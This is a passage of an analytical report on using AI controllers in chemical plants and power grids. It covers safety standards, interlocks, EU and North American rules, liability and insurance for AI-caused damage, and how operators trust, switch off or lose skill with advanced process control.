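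TS 22440 isn't finished. ISO/IEC list its third part, which contains worked examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026. IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on the third edition of its general part closed on November 13, 2026, though IEC (2026) still lists it as in development. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

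The two projects depend on each other. In BSI's draft of the general part, IEC 61508 applies to Class I software, and to Class II only in combination with TS 22440. The draft scope of the software part also mentions Class III but doesn't make clear what would apply to it. If the new edition is published on time and TS 22440 is not, the rule for Class II systems will refer developers to an unfinished document.

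The edition now in force dates from 2010 and barely covers AI. It lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, so a developer who uses it anyway should document why. TR 5469 notes that some other safety standards forbid AI outright. Even these bans apply to a company only where a law, contract or certificate requires it to follow the standard.

### Certifying the limits instead

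The usual solution is to keep the AI outside the safety function and certify the equipment that limits it. Yokkaichi works this way, and staff there cited its safety instrumentation when Yokogawa asked whether AI control worried them. The assessor examines an interlock with a written specification, its own sensor and a few lines of logic. The AI doesn't have to be explainable, provided that it can't change the interlock or block its command.

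This arrangement allowed the chemical plant and the data centres to use learned controllers without waiting for TS 22440. It is less of an escape than it seems, however, because a bad controller makes the interlock act more often. The expected frequency of accidents is roughly

accidents per year = dangerous control failures per year × chance that the interlock fails

Under IEC 61511, analysts may not assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous situations less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year, unless its makers built it to the safety standard. If an AI controller has run for four years without causing a dangerous situation, that record is still too short to rule out a rate of 0.75 a year.

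| Control failures assumed | Chance that the interlock fails | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 a year | 1 in 100 | One in about 1,100 years |
| 0.75 a year | 1 in 100 | One in about 130 years |
| 0.75 a year | 1 in 1,000 | One in about 1,300 years |

A cautious analyst might therefore ask for a better interlock or another layer of protection before letting the AI act. In practice, alarms and limits on the AI's commands would catch many failures before they reached the interlock, but the owner still needs evidence that those layers work independently.

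The limits should account for the state of the column as well as the position of the outlet valve. If the valve's permitted range is 35% to 50% open, a setting of 35% is within the range but may still be dangerous when the level is already high and rising. Suppose the level can rise by two percentage points a minute, and conventional control needs five minutes to stop the rise. To keep the level below a trip limit of 80%, conventional control must take over from the AI by the time the level reaches 70%.

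TR 5469 describes a smoother method from control theory, the barrier function. In a simple form, it lets the level h rise only at a speed in proportion to the remaining margin:

dh/dt ≤ α (h_max − h)

With h_max at 80% and α at 0.1 per minute, the level may rise by one percentage point a minute at 70%, but by only 0.2 points a minute at 78%. The AI can act freely in the middle of the range, and the restriction tightens gradually near the edge. The guarantee holds only if the model correctly predicts how fast the column fills and the valve can always slow the rise enough. If engineers make the limits too tight, the AI can only follow them, and the plant gains nothing from using it.

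A human supervisor is a poor substitute for such limits. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from a self-driving car because it is going strangely slowly, not realising that the road is icy.

### Harm inside the limits

Certified limits cover only the hazards that engineers identified. They protect people from a flooded column, but they don't ensure that the AI controls the process well. Suppose a controller keeps the level, pressure and temperature within their limits but lets impurities into the product, and laboratory tests detect them six hours later. A column that makes four tonnes an hour would by then have produced 24 tonnes of off-specification material without triggering an interlock.

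A controller can also cause damage through a series of moves that are each acceptable. If it switches the valve between 35% and 50% every minute, each position is within the range, but the valve makes 1,440 moves a day and may wear out early. A limit on how often the valve can move would prevent this, but someone has to think of including it. On a grid, a controller with permission to curtail wind farms can waste a lot of energy while keeping every line below its maximum.

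Even when an interlock works perfectly, restarting a column after a shutdown can take many hours, and shutting down and starting up have their own hazards. Owners therefore need to measure product quality, wear and trips separately, because the interlock's certificate does not cover them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI system intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This classification brings legal duties, but none of the practices that the Act prohibits concerns industrial control.

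Those duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, moved the date to December 2, 2027, citing late technical standards and slow national preparations. Systems already on the market by the new date will have to comply only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AI systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if they are not modified, which could affect some publicly owned utilities.

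The amendment also narrows the definition of "safety component". An AI system now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI used only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience doesn't count. But DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger people's health and safety.

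| AI system | Likely treatment | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Detects dangerous pressure in a gas network and closes a valve | High-risk, as a safety component in gas supply | December 2, 2027 |
| Saves electricity at a water company's pumps, where a failure only wastes power | Not high-risk | None |
| Protects a pressure vessel that needs outside assessment under EU product law | High-risk, as part of a regulated product | August 2, 2028 |
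| Acts as a safety component in a machine | Outside the Act's direct high-risk duties | When the EU adds AI requirements to its machinery rules |

Some cases are less clear, such as an AI controller that saves energy on a district-heating network but could burst a pipe if it failed. Its supplier can't avoid the law just by calling it an optimiser. But if a separate relief valve reliably prevents the burst, the supplier has a good argument that a failure of the AI endangers nobody. The conventional protection that satisfies a safety assessor may therefore also keep the AI out of the high-risk category.

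High-risk systems need risk management, documentation, event records, human oversight, and evidence of accuracy and security. For safety components in energy supply, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. This probably takes less work than a full functional-safety assessment. DLA Piper adds that providers will need written agreements with the suppliers of their models and components, covering technical access and assistance. Such agreements could also fill the gap in documentation that the SANS survey found.

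Retraining complicates the exemption for older systems. Under the Act, a change that the provider planned for in its first conformity assessment is not a substantial modification. A controller installed before the deadline may never have had such an assessment, so its owner will find it harder to show that later retraining was planned.

Some grid engineers read the Act more strictly than its text requires. Picault and Goubet of RTE write that power grids must comply with it as critical infrastructure and therefore need human oversight. But the Act requires oversight only for high-risk systems, and an assistant that only runs studies would probably not be one. Even for high-risk systems, a person must be able to understand, override and stop the system, but need not approve every action. If grid companies plan around the stricter reading, it will slow AI control as a real ban would.

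### Reliability rules in North America

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada, and grid companies that break them can be fined. Many of the standards require certain results regardless of the software used. For example, a company that balances supply and demand in an area may not let its area control error exceed a frequency-dependent limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes. An AI controller would have to meet the same limit that automatic generation control meets now.

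The rules on staff are more restrictive. Companies that balance or operate the transmission grid must have people with a NERC certificate at their real-time control desks. These operators don't have to approve every command, since automatic generation control already acts without approval. But software can't hold the certificate, so a company can't legally leave its control room to an AI system. It could use AI to reduce the work at each desk, which may let it run fewer desks.

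NERC's cyber-security standards also require companies to control and document changes to important grid systems. This is routine for software that changes twice a year, but a model that retrains every night could need a new approval each day unless the company can get the retraining process itself approved. A model that stays fixed between planned updates fits these rules much better.

### Guidelines in Japan and advice on security

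Japan has dealt with AI in plants mainly through guidance. In 2020 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), with the labour ministry and the national fire agency, published guidelines on assessing the reliability of AI in plant safety. They link the plant's needs to requirements for the AI, and those requirements to checks on its data and model. For the column, the need might be to keep the level from ever flooding it. The AI would then have to predict the level to within, say, two percentage points, and its developers would check that the training data included winter and summer.

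The guidelines give companies a way to organise evidence, but they are voluntary and don't create a licence that companies must obtain. Yokogawa reports that Keiichiro Kobuchi, who proposed the Yokkaichi project for the supplier, and Masataka Masutani, a manager at the plant's owner, had worked together on the committee that wrote the guidelines. Both companies therefore knew well what evidence to collect. Their involvement also means that people with an interest in AI control helped write the advice on how to judge it.

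The guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is also voluntary. It advises against using language models for safety decisions and recommends designs in which the plant sends data out to an AI system without giving that system permanent access to the plant. Such designs suit AI that only monitors or advises. Closed-loop control needs a return path for commands, and an attacker who takes over the AI can use the same path.

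Owners can reduce this risk by running the model on a computer inside the plant's control network, or by strictly limiting what an outside model can send back. For example, a gateway might accept one number a minute, check that it is between 35 and 50, and reject all other traffic. An attacker could then move the valve only within the range the AI already had, although that is still enough to spoil product or wear out the valve. To take either measure, owners first need to know which connections exist.

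## Liability and insurance when an AI controller causes damage

When an AI controller ruins product or damages equipment without crossing a certified limit, the plant's owner bears the loss unless it can recover the money from a supplier or an insurer. But contracts usually cap what suppliers owe, EU product liability law doesn't cover damage to business property, and many property policies exclude damage caused by computer errors. The owner can therefore end up paying for most of the damage even if its staff did nothing wrong.

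### An accident within the limits

In this invented case, a chemical plant has to cool each batch at a set rate to form crystals of the right size. An AI controller can set the coolant temperature anywhere between −5°C and 5°C, and is designed to save electricity. One night it sets the temperature to 4°C. The batch cools too slowly, and the crystals come out the wrong size. The refrigeration compressor, an old model with no limit on how often it can start, has so little load that it switches on and off every few minutes until its motor burns out. The interlocks don't act because every reading stays within its limits.

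The losses total €2 million: €300,000 for the batch, €500,000 to replace the compressor, and €1.2 million for three weeks of lost production. One company developed the model, an integrator connected it to the plant and set the permitted range, and a third company supplied the distributed control system (DCS).

| Who might pay | What the owner has to show | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A careful developer would have tested the model at light load | The model met the agreed specification, and the owner's data contained no such cases |
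| Integrator | The range was unsafe for this recipe, or a limit on compressor starts was missing | The owner approved the range and didn't mention the compressor's age |
| DCS vendor | The system failed to do what the contract promised | It carried out a valid command correctly |
| Owner's insurer | The policy covers this kind of damage | An exclusion applies, which the insurer normally has to prove |

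The DCS vendor has the strongest position, because its product worked.

### Negligence and contract caps

To win a negligence claim, the owner has to show that a supplier owed it a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable supplier would have been, and so caused the damage. A well-trained and well-tested model can still make mistakes, so a bad set point doesn't prove carelessness. Following a safety standard is useful evidence of care, but a court can still find the supplier negligent.

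US courts sometimes weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. Suppose the accident has a 4% chance of happening each year, and a rule limiting compressor starts would have cost €5,000 to add. The rule would have saved the compressor and the lost production, together worth €1.7 million, so it was worth €68,000 in the first year alone. Leaving it out looks careless. But the integrator could have asked about the compressor, and the owner could have volunteered the information. A court may divide the blame, and the owner then can't recover its own share.

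Lost production is also harder to recover when it doesn't result from physical damage. In *Spartan Steel*, an English case of 1972, contractors cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The court awarded the factory the value of the metal spoiled in the furnace and the profit on it, but nothing for the batches it couldn't process while the power was off, because that loss didn't follow from any physical damage to its property. The owner in the invented case has a stronger claim because a broken compressor stopped its production. If the AI had shut down the line for three weeks without damaging anything, a negligence claim for the lost production would probably fail in England.

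How much the owner recovers often depends more on the contract than on who was negligent. Suppliers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees and exclude lost production. If the integrator charges €150,000 a year on those terms, the owner can prove that the integrator was entirely at fault and still recover only €150,000 of its €2 million loss. Suing for negligence rather than breach of contract seldom helps, because a well-drafted cap covers those claims too.

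Courts usually enforce such caps between businesses. Section 2-719 of the US Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods, lets the parties exclude consequential losses unless the exclusion is unconscionable, and excluding a commercial loss is not presumed unconscionable. The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 is stricter about suppliers' standard terms, which must be reasonable. An owner may be able to avoid the cap by suing a developer it has no contract with, but it must then persuade a court that the developer owed it a duty of care.

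A supplier has good reason to insist on a liability cap. One accident like this would cost the integrator more than 13 years of fees, while the owner keeps most of the energy savings. An owner that wants a higher cap will probably have to pay for it.

### What the EU directive leaves out

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. It counts software as a product and applies to products that go on the market or into service from December 9, 2026. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that the directive also covers software supplied as a cloud service.

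The directive doesn't help the plant owner, because only natural persons can claim under it and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The batch, the compressor and the lost production are therefore not covered, and the owner has to rely on its contracts and national law. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in the second half of 2025.

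The result changes if someone gets hurt, for example if a part flies off the compressor and injures a visiting contractor. The contractor can claim against the manufacturer of the AI software, but has to prove the injury, a defect in the software, and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts have to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the product goes into service.

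Several rules make this easier to prove. If the contractor presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the contractor shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, for example with test records.

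A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. That defence fails if the defect comes from software updates within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that retrains its model remotely every night is therefore responsible for each night's version. If the owner retrains the model, and this creates a new hazard that the developer's risk assessment didn't foresee, the owner may count as the manufacturer. An owner that develops a controller for its own use may also count as the manufacturer.

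Contractual liability caps don't limit what an injured contractor can recover. The manufacturer also can't pay the contractor less because the plant owner was careless too, though it may be able to reclaim part of the money afterwards under national law. A developer can therefore owe an injured person full compensation for a faulty set point, but owe the plant owner no more than a year's fees for the same fault.

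A controller already in service stays under the 1985 directive, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update may bring it under the new one. The new directive may take effect unevenly, because member states have to write its rules into national law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by December 4. In the UK, the Law Commission proposed in October to treat software and AI as products, but its final report isn't due until late 2027.

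### Why a regulated utility can lose even when AI saves money

The US Federal Power Act allows penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation of a grid reliability rule, before adjustment for inflation. If a utility's AI let the area control error stay outside its limit for too long, the utility couldn't avoid a penalty by blaming the developer, and a liability cap in their contract would limit how much of the penalty it could recover from the developer.

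Utilities also risk being unable to recover their costs. US regulators generally let them charge customers for prudent spending, and judge prudence by what managers knew or should have known at the time. A bad outcome alone therefore doesn't make a decision imprudent, but regulators may ask whether a careful manager would have waited before using a new kind of controller.

Suppose an AI dispatch system saves a utility $3 million of fuel a year, all of which goes to customers through lower rates. The system also has a 1% chance each year of making an error that forces the utility to buy $10 million of replacement power, which the regulator would not let it charge to customers. Shareholders would then lose an average of $100,000 a year while customers gain $3 million, so the utility has a financial reason to reject a system that is clearly worth having. Letting the utility keep 10% of the savings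 would give shareholders $300,000 a year and reverse that incentive. The regulator could also approve a trial in advance, which would make a later finding of imprudence less likely.

European utilities could also be liable under product liability law, because the directive treats electricity as a product. In a 2022 case against the French network operator Enedis, brought under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that an operator that changes the voltage of electricity for final customers counts as a producer of that electricity. If an AI controller caused a voltage surge that destroyed household appliances, their owners could claim compensation from the operator.

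### Which policy covers the compressor

The owner's property policy may not cover damage caused by an AI controller, because of wording that insurers introduced to deal with cyber risk. Hinshaw's *Insurers Take Steps to Reduce Silent Cyber Exposure* (2020) reproduces two exclusions that the Lloyd's Market Association, a London insurance body, issued in November 2019. Both define a "cyber incident" to include any error or omission in the use or operation of a computer system, even if no hacker is involved. LMA 5401 excludes all the resulting damage, while LMA 5400 still covers a fire or explosion that follows directly from an accidental incident. A motor that burned out without starting a fire would probably not be covered under a policy with either clause.

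*Cyber Property Damage*, a guide by the broker Lockton, reports that most property policies now contain cyber exclusions, and that LMA 5400 also removes cover for the related machinery breakdown and business interruption. The owner could therefore have to pay the full €2 million.

The owner can reply that the AI made no error, since it worked as designed and stayed within its limits. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, says the harder cases for insurers are expensive decisions by systems that operate as designed. But to recover from the developer or integrator, the owner has to argue that somebody made a mistake, which would weaken its insurance claim.

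A cyber policy may not cover the damage either. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* explains that most such policies assume a specific security event, such as unauthorised access, but an AI system can cause a loss using access its owner deliberately gave it.

#### Exclusions for AI

In January 2026, Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard wording for US insurers, released three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), the broadest removes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from general liability policies, and another removes injury and damage from cover for products and completed work.

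These policies pay for claims by others, so the exclusions don't affect the owner's claim for its own compressor. They matter if the owner sues the integrator and the integrator's insurer refuses to pay. The exclusions apply only to generative AI, a definition that probably includes a language-model agent that picks a temperature but not a reinforcement-learning controller that does the same job.

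Some insurers want broader exclusions. *The coverage gap*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that WR Berkley proposed to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would apply to both kinds of controller. AIG also sought permission for an exclusion but told a regulator it had no plans to use it yet. PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots* adds that state regulators approved more than 80% of the exclusion requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many policies contain it.

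*“A-Eye” On Coverage* (Childress, 2026) argues that many AI losses still fall within traditional policies. Executives at the broker Marsh oppose broad AI exclusions because AI is hard to separate from the other causes of a loss, according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). In the invented accident, for example, an old compressor and a badly chosen range contributed as much as the model did. Marsh's chief executive also said there had been very few claims so far, so insurers are writing these exclusions with little evidence of what AI losses cost. Some UK insurers have begun to state that their policies cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

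#### Cover written for AI

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has the product closest to what the owner needs. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes cover for a company's own losses when its AI underperforms, and lists reinforcement learning among the insurable methods. The cover doesn't require anyone to be legally liable. The industrial example is AI that inspects finished cars, which makes thousands of similar decisions and so gives the insurer an error rate it can use to set a price. Munich Re describes AI insurance as suited to frequent, small losses, but the ruined compressor is a rare, large one.

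Suppliers can buy cover as well. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) describes a policy that pays up to 15 million euros or dollars if a model misses a defined standard of performance. A developer with this cover could afford to offer its customers a guarantee above the usual cap, but the guarantee would have to describe the failure. For example, a promise to save 10% of the electricity wouldn't cover a burned-out motor. Chaucer and Armilla (2026) offer separate limits for AI liability of $25 million or more, with rules agreed in advance for dividing a loss between AI, cyber and technology cover. Those rules address the kind of dispute the owner faces over its property policy.

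Insurers have gone further with robots. Tokio Marine planned to start selling AI robot insurance in Japan in November 2026, at premiums about 20% above those for conventional industrial equipment, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile*. The policy covers repairs, third-party claims and the cost of substitute workers. This shows that an insurer can price the risk of AI that moves physical equipment, although a robot is easier to value and replace than a chemical plant's production.

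Owners also need to check how much a policy would pay for an AI claim. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a cyber policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000 on such a claim. Insurers keep their limits for AI claims low partly because one faulty model could cause losses at many customers at once. For example, ten plants that receive the same bad update could all lose their compressors in the same week.

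### A small chance of a large loss

An insurance exclusion can make AI control a bad investment even if the AI is as safe as the people it replaces. Suppose the controller saves €60,000 of electricity a year. Under manual control, the plant has a 4% chance each year of a €2 million accident, and insurance pays everything above the first €250,000. The owner's expected loss is 4% of €250,000, or €10,000 a year. If the AI has the same 4% chance of causing the accident but its accidents are uninsured, the expected loss is 4% of €2 million, or €80,000 a year, and the €70,000 increase is more than the electricity savings.

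All the figures in this table are invented, and premiums stay the same in every case.

| Case | Owner's expected loss, manual | Owner's expected loss, AI | Net gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI equally safe, only manual accidents insured | €10,000 | €80,000 | −€10,000 |
| AI half as likely to cause the accident, only manual accidents insured | €10,000 | €40,000 | €30,000 |
| AI equally safe, both insured | €10,000 | €10,000 | €60,000 |
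| AI equally safe, neither insured | €80,000 | €80,000 | €60,000 |

If insurance covers only accidents under manual control, using the AI breaks even at an accident rate of 3.5% a year. The plant would have to run for about 86 years without an accident to be 95% confident that the rate is below 3.5%. At 4% a year, the AI would lose money on average, but the plant would still have a 66% chance of going ten years without an accident. Its managers would then see €600,000 of savings and no sign that using the AI was a bad decision.

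Special AI insurance wouldn't necessarily fix this. It would protect the owner from a sudden €2 million bill, but to cover claims for the part of the loss above €250,000, an insurer would have to charge at least €70,000 a year on average, which is more than the AI saves on electricity.

### Human error and the value of logs

Human operators also cause accidents. In 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation column during a start-up, partly because a faulty instrument showed the level falling while it was rising. The resulting explosion and fire killed 15 people. A fair assessment of AI control has to compare its accidents with those human operators would have caused. An AI that halves the accident rate can be worth having even without insurance, as the second row of the table shows.

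The gap in insurance coverage between accidents caused by people and by AI may also be smaller than assumed in the first row. An operator who types a bad set point into the DCS is also using a computer system, so the Lloyd's clauses could exclude that accident too. The fourth row would then apply, and AI would have its full advantage. An owner needs to know what its policy pays for human mistakes before concluding that AI makes it worse off.

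AI control can also leave better evidence. Hinton (2026), in *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?*, quotes Yoav Levy, who runs the monitoring company Upstream, as saying that hacking, faulty software and a wrong setting can all cause the same damage, but each may point to a different party and policy. Levy has a commercial interest in saying this, but the invented accident supports his point. A complete log would show that the model chose 4°C, that the DCS carried out the command correctly, and that the compressor then started far more often than usual. That would nearly rule out a claim against the DCS vendor and turn attention to the permitted range. When an operator enters the same value, the DCS records the number and the time, but the reason may exist only in the operator's memory.

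The records help the owner only if it can get them. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the predictions behind each set point may be stored there too, so the contract should require the developer to keep them and hand them over after an accident. Logs can also damage the owner's case. If they show that the AI system had warned about frequent compressor starts for a week and nobody acted, the integrator can use that in its defence.

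## Why operators switch AI control on or off

Operators at Google's data centres and the Yokkaichi chemical plant can switch off their AI controllers at any time, and a controller saves nothing while it is off. Operators have long had the same choice with advanced process control (APC), which also adjusts equipment without approval. They have switched off many APC controllers, or narrowed their limits until the controllers did very little, often for good reasons. Experiments on AI advice in control rooms are few and small, so some caution about AI is also reasonable.

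### What an operator risks

Managers notice accidents more easily than small savings. Suppose a controller saves €300 a shift compared with manual operation, but once in every 1,000 shifts it causes an upset that costs €60,000. The upsets cost an average of €60 a shift, so the company still gains an average of €240 a shift. An operator who works 200 shifts a year gets one of these upsets about every five years and has to explain why the controller was on. The €300 is hard to distinguish from normal changes in the energy bill, so the operator is unlikely to get credit for it. Leaving the controller off is therefore safer for the operator, although it costs the company €48,000 a year.

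Fear of blame is a plausible motive, but there is little direct evidence of how often it matters. In *Switching off*, Boder gives about a dozen reasons why operators switch APC off. Most are faults in the controller or gaps in training, and none is fear of blame. But Boder is an APC consultant, and operators may not tell him that they worry about blame.

Operators also have to judge actions without knowing the reasons for them. An APC controller may adjust several variables at once to keep one measurement within its limit. If operators dislike the combination, Boder says, the controller may be right and the operators may need training, or the controller may not account for something they know about the unit. Both cases can look the same on the screen. At Yokkaichi, the AI moved valves in ways the operators didn't recognize, and they called a manager to ask whether they could stop it.

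An operator who may have to take over also needs time to do it. APC holds temperatures and pressures steadier than people do, so a plant can run closer to its limits. Suppose a furnace must stay below 900°C, and its temperature rises by 2.5°C a minute if control fails. An operator who runs it at 880°C has eight minutes to respond, but a controller that runs it at 895°C leaves only two. McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* describes a metals company where operators set overly conservative temperature limits and lost heat that could have made the furnace more efficient, though such limits can also give operators more time to respond.

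### How much a controller saves in practice

The *service factor* is the share of a plant's running time for which a controller is on. If S is the yearly saving from a controller that is always on and free to move, the actual saving is roughly

S × f × e

where f is the service factor and e is the share of the normal saving that the controller achieves while it is on. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) cites average service factors of 86% in a Shell survey and 77% in a study of ethylene plants. The table applies them to a controller that could save €1 million a year. The other figures are invented.

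| Case | Service factor (f) | Saving achieved while on (e) | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell survey average, free to move | 86% | 100% | €860,000 |
| Ethylene plant average, free to move | 77% | 100% | €770,000 |
| Often off, free to move | 60% | 100% | €600,000 |
| Almost always on, tight limits | 95% | 20% | €190,000 |

A manager who looked only at the service factor would prefer the controller with tight limits, which saves less than a third as much as the one that is often off. Savings also depend on which hours the controller is off. If half of the possible savings come from a fifth of the hours, and operators take over in exactly those hours, the service factor is 80% but the plant gets only 50% of the savings.

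Boder found an extreme case of tight limits at an oil refinery that had left its optimiser off for quite a while. The optimiser coordinated several controllers on a catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Operators had gradually narrowed most of the limits until the software had nothing left to adjust. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers. Each restriction can look harmless to the person who sets it, but halving the permitted ranges of ten variables leaves only one in 1,024 of the possible combinations of settings. The savings may fall less steeply, because a good setting may remain within the limits.

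Oil & Gas Journal reports that APC and optimisation systems commonly deliver only half of their original value within three years. Honeywell Process Solutions' *How to cut your advanced process control costs* (2019) cites a survey in which the benefits fell by 30% to 50% over the same period, and warns that they can disappear within seven years. Both sources promote ways to prevent the decline, so the size of the decline is less certain than the fact that it happens. Oil & Gas Journal also estimates that 65% of these applications fail within about three years. That is hard to reconcile with service factors of 77% and 86%, unless "fail" includes controllers that are on but achieve little, or the surveyed companies maintained theirs unusually well.

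### Why APC stops working well, and what brings it back

Operators lose confidence in many controllers because the plant has changed and the controller's model no longer fits it. The company's goals can also change. A controller tuned to maximise output may perform poorly when demand falls and the plant needs to minimise costs, because different limits then restrict it.

Often nobody has enough time to fix these problems. Dhaliwal says in *Making APC Work* that APC takes up only 15% to 20% of the workload of the engineers responsible for it, and that they pay less attention to it after installation. Some operators may also miss training. Boder has visited sites where an operator came on shift without ever having seen the controller, which he considers a legitimate reason to switch it off.

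He recommends asking operators how they run the unit by hand before designing the controller, then training every shift at the control panel and on a simulator. Engineers should keep checking the models. They should also divide large controllers into smaller ones, because operators tend to switch off a whole controller when one part works badly. The metals company that McKinsey describes also asked its operators and metallurgists to check what each controller was set to achieve, and gave managers dashboards of the controllers' performance.

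Specialists disagree about whether operators should be able to change the limits. Locking them prevents operators from gradually disabling the controller. Operators who are unhappy with the controller then have to switch it off, which makes the problem visible to engineers. But locked limits also stop good operators from making useful adjustments, and Boder says few sites use them.

All this advice comes from experience rather than trials of each measure. Retraining a learned controller adds a complication, because it may change behaviour that operators had learned to predict.

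### Losing the skill to take over

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough and leave people the rest. Operators must take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation, but they have had less practice because the automation normally does the work. Until then, they mostly watch a screen. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026), which summarises this line of argument, notes that people do this poorly. It adds that automation meant to remove operators' errors often introduces designers' errors instead.

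An experiment at Lamar University in Texas suggests that operators lose skill when advanced process control (APC) runs the process for them. The Center for Operator Performance commissioned the study, and its founder, Dave Strobhar, described it in Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023). Engineering students trained for about three weeks to run a debutaniser, a type of distillation column, and then spent different lengths of time with APC on. After one week they had lost about 10% of their skill. After two weeks their accuracy had fallen from about 60% to about 30%. It fell no further when APC stayed on for up to six weeks.

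Strobhar expects real operators to show a similar pattern, but not the same numbers. This expectation is uncertain because people with three weeks of training may forget faster than people with 20 years of experience. The levelling-off is evidence against the idea that skills keep declining for as long as the automation runs.

How much the loss of manual skills matters depends on whether the plant can shut down when automation fails. Strobhar says that some batch plants have become too complex to run by hand, and their owners accept this. A large continuous process usually can't shut down every time the APC fails, so its operators still need manual skills. While APC is on, it performs like an experienced operator, which could partly make up for experienced operators retiring.

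Working with automation can also make people better at judging when to trust it. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a field study of UK air traffic controllers, found that they continually refine this judgment. It helps them notice bad recommendations, but it doesn't replace practice in doing the task by hand.

### Experiments with AI advice

Researchers have mostly tested AI advice on students. For *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues recruited 92 people, mainly chemical-engineering students, to handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The first group had alarms in no particular order and procedures on paper. The second had a system that put important alarms first, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus AI advice. The AI detected faults early, described their consequences and gave a shortened procedure. The table compares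 the third and fourth groups, which differed only in the AI advice.

| Fault | Significant differences with AI advice |
|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, more accurate settings |
| Reactor cooling fails, causing an alarm flood | More alarms acknowledged |

The AI advice therefore helped with the two simpler faults but made no clear difference in the alarm flood, when people most need help. In that scenario, participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field operator repaired the cooling. Without AI, putting important alarms first reduced the error rate in this scenario, but the researchers made dozens of comparisons, so that result could be due to chance. The groups compared in the table had only 21 people each, so the researchers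 could also have missed a moderate benefit from the AI.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 participants on the same simulator, probably including some of the same people. Those with AI advice responded faster and reported less workload. They also scored lower on overall performance and awareness of what was happening in the plant, although the abstract says awareness increased. Eye tracking showed they looked more at the AI's suggestions than at the procedures. The study treated the AI's recommended values as ideal, so it couldn't test whether people would catch a bad recommendation.

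Evidence from working grid operators is even more limited. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) examines GridOptions, which suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead. All eight senior operators who use it at TenneT, the Dutch and German transmission system operator, took part. They averaged 90 out of 100 on a set of tasks and 69 for trust. The task score shows that they could use the tool, but doesn't show whether it improved their decisions. Viebahn and colleagues, some of whom work at TenneT, note that they didn't test what happens when the AI suggests a poor solution.

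In a US study, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), an experienced power engineer mostly ignored an AI tool's recommendations. He worked on simulated grid problems with and without advice from the tool, an early prototype, and performed about the same either way. He had good reasons to distrust it. The tool identified equipment by number instead of by the substation names that operators use, and its advice often departed from normal operating practice. One person's results can't show how other operators would behave.

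### When people follow wrong advice

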